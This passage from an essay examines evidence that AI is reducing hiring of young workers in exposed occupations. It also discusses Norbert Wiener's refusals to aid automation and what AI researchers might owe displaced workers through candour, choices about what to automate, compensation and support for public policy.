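The best current evidence comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms that use ADP for payroll and together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, then compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

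They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

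This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, and they didn't dismiss more of them. The decline was steepest in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. Where people use it more to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among older workers.

Critics have suggested other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed, at firms with records going back to 2018.

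| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Remote work probably explains only a modest part of the gap, which also appears among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. They suspect the disagreement comes from the data, because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. Lambert and Schindler also identified junior workers by role instead of age.

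Education is a more serious difficulty, because controlling for it halves the gap. Workers in exposed jobs are more likely to be graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people get from formal education. If so, controlling for education hides part of AI's effect, and the larger gap is closer to the truth.

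The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large national survey, and the survey's figure was too uncertain to rule out zero. The three economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes part of the discrepancy to recent changes in how the survey is weighted. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. Together, these findings are good evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause.

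None of these figures show laboratory researchers losing work. Anthropic's staff study has no data on dismissals or recruitment, and the payroll study doesn't separate laboratories from other employers. The very large sums that laboratories offer to hire one another's researchers suggest that demand for the best of them is still strong. Researchers who say they accept displacement are therefore mostly accepting something that hasn't happened to them yet, though it may already be happening to recent college graduates.

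### Norbert Wiener's refusals

The mathematician Norbert Wiener faced this problem before there was any such evidence. According to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*, he developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers.

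In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) published his refusal to give a company a paper. He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information was not necessarily innocent, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere if it tried hard enough, so his refusal was only a formal protest. But it let him raise the question in public, and he hoped other scientists would make their own decisions about similar requests.

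In *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable but of "limited utility". He thought some of Wiener's critics had lower moral standards but better logic.

In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) argues that the first industrial revolution devalued the human arm and that the next would devalue the brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, but the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Wiener thought scientists couldn't suppress the new technology, and that trying to would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers".

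Careful people use the same premise to justify joining a laboratory, but Wiener drew a different conclusion. He thought scientists should make sure the public understood what was coming, and should keep their own work to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. He had also talked to one or two senior people in the American labour movement, who were sympathetic but agreed with him that the unions weren't prepared for questions of this size.

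In 1949 a large industrial company asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control systems. He would have recommended a small, cheap computer connected to instruments that measured what a machine was doing and to motors that adjusted it. He expected this design to lead to factories without workers, and he refused to advise the company because he didn't want to be responsible for the unemployment.

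He then wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he said that refusing wasn't enough, because the method was obvious and other people would soon suggest it. He proposed that the union help produce the machines itself and secure the profits for workers. If Reuther preferred to suppress the idea completely, Wiener would support that too. He asked for no payment in either case.

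Wiener thought that if the union wasn't interested, he would probably have to give his ideas to a company with a decent labour policy. This resembles the argument for working at the most careful laboratory. But he said he knew of no company that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

The Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) contains correspondence between Wiener and Walter Reuther up to 1952. However, Wiener's campaign never led to the coordinated planning he wanted, according to a history quoted at length in the forum post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*.

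Wiener wasn't entirely consistent. In 1947 he wrote that scientists couldn't suppress the technology, but about two years later he offered to help suppress it. Still, his example weakens the excuse that someone else would do the work. He believed someone else would do his, and took that as a reason to do more than refuse. He tried to help the people who would bear the loss by offering them information they could use.

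### Whether later generations make up for it

Wiener guessed that an unemployment crisis would come within 10 to 20 years, or within two if there was a war. Twenty years later, American unemployment was below 4%. This supports the best defence of researchers who displace workers, which is that technical progress has always put some people out of work and left later generations better off. If new technology had required the consent of every worker it displaced, most of those workers' descendants would still be poor.

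The forum post quotes an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that shows why automation need not cause lasting unemployment. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units produce ten of each. A machine then halves the labour needed for a hot dog. If everyone kept the same job, there would be twice as many hot dogs as buns, so five units of labour move to making buns. Everyone still has work, and the same 30 units now produce 15 of each.

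But the example assumes that people can move to making buns. If a machine could make both without labour, there would be plenty of food and no jobs in either trade. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that employment and wages kept growing through earlier waves of technology because people have a broad range of abilities and could move to work that machines couldn't do. The laboratories are trying to build systems that would leave no such work.

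So the defence is strongest for people who expect AI to remain limited, doing some tasks very well and others badly, because they can reasonably point to the past. A researcher who expects AI to do nearly everything within a few years can't rely on the same history, because she expects the condition that made it turn out well to disappear. Several commenters on the forum post make a similar point about Wiener. They think he was describing machines that could replace ordinary human judgement, and that the low unemployment of later decades doesn't show he was wrong because those machines had not yet arrived.

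Even when progress makes later generations richer, the losses fall on the workers who live through the change. According to the history quoted in the post, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation from the 1960s, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. One commenter points out that a worker who moves from a unionised factory to a supermarket is still employed but has dropped a social class. In Britain, wages lagged well behind output for decades during the Industrial Revolution, according to the economic historian Robert Allen. A clerk who is 23 now could spend most of her working life in a similar period.

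Long-run gains can justify allowing a technology without settling what the people who benefit owe to those who lose out. If the gains are as large as the laboratories expect, there will be more than enough money to help those who lose out.

### What the displaced might be owed

A person can owe help without having done anything wrong. An engineer, for example, may have to help switch off a faulty tool even if nobody blames her for the fault. Researchers who automate other people's work have at least two reasons to help those who lose by it. They profit from the automation, and many of them, unlike most earlier inventors, expect the losses.

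| What they might owe | What one researcher can do | What she can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Candour about forecasts | Say what she expects, how sure she is and why | Publish her company's confidential figures |
| Care about what to automate | Decline or reshape projects on her own team | Decide how customers use a general model |
| Compensation | Give away some of her pay or shares | Find everyone who lost out, or make others who gained pay their part |
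| Support for public policy | Speak, vote, give evidence and advise unions | Pass a law |

Candour is the duty that an individual researcher can come closest to fulfilling. Jasmine Sun found that many people in the industry expect large-scale job displacement within a few years. Someone about to borrow money for an accountancy course would want to know that, and also how uncertain the forecast is. A student who had given up on a career in 1949 because of Wiener's letter would have lost out for nothing. A candid researcher should therefore give a probability and a date, and say what would change her mind.

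A researcher will find it hard to choose which jobs her work automates, because a general research agent can also do office work. She has more control over her own team. If agents now do the tasks on which junior engineers used to learn, she can argue for keeping some junior posts and spend time teaching the people in them. Building tools that assist workers instead of replacing them may also do less harm. But in the payroll data, occupations where people mostly use Claude as an assistant showed clearer gains for workers over 40 than for those in their early twenties, so such tools may not help young clerks find jobs.

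Compensating displaced workers quickly becomes too expensive for individuals. Suppose a laboratory's models put 100,000 clerks out of work for a year, and each loses $40,000. If the laboratory's 4,000 staff split the $4 billion total equally, each would pay $1 million, or two-thirds of the average stock award at OpenAI in 2025. Some of them could afford that once, but few could afford it every year. Asking them to pay it all would also be unfair, since the clerks' former employers have saved $4 billion in wages, less whatever they pay for the AI.

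It is also hard to know whom to pay. If firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people, many of the people who lose out will never have had the job. Nobody can name the 21 people missing from the example of 110, so severance pay wouldn't reach them. To reach them, help would have to cover everyone in their position, for example through subsidised first jobs or a basic income. Only a government could provide either on the necessary scale.

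Companies find it easier to help people they already know. Anthropic said in its staff study that it was considering retraining and new career paths for its own employees, who are among the workers best able to look after themselves. It also said it was helping an outside organisation, CodePath, adapt computer science courses. That work is more useful to young people looking for a first job.

A researcher can't change public policy by herself, but she can fulfill a duty to make a serious attempt. Wiener did so when he took his idea to the union. A researcher today could explain to a clerks' union which tasks her agents will probably be able to do next year, while its members still have time to bargain over them. She would need to keep her employer's secrets, but could base most of her advice on what the laboratories have already published.
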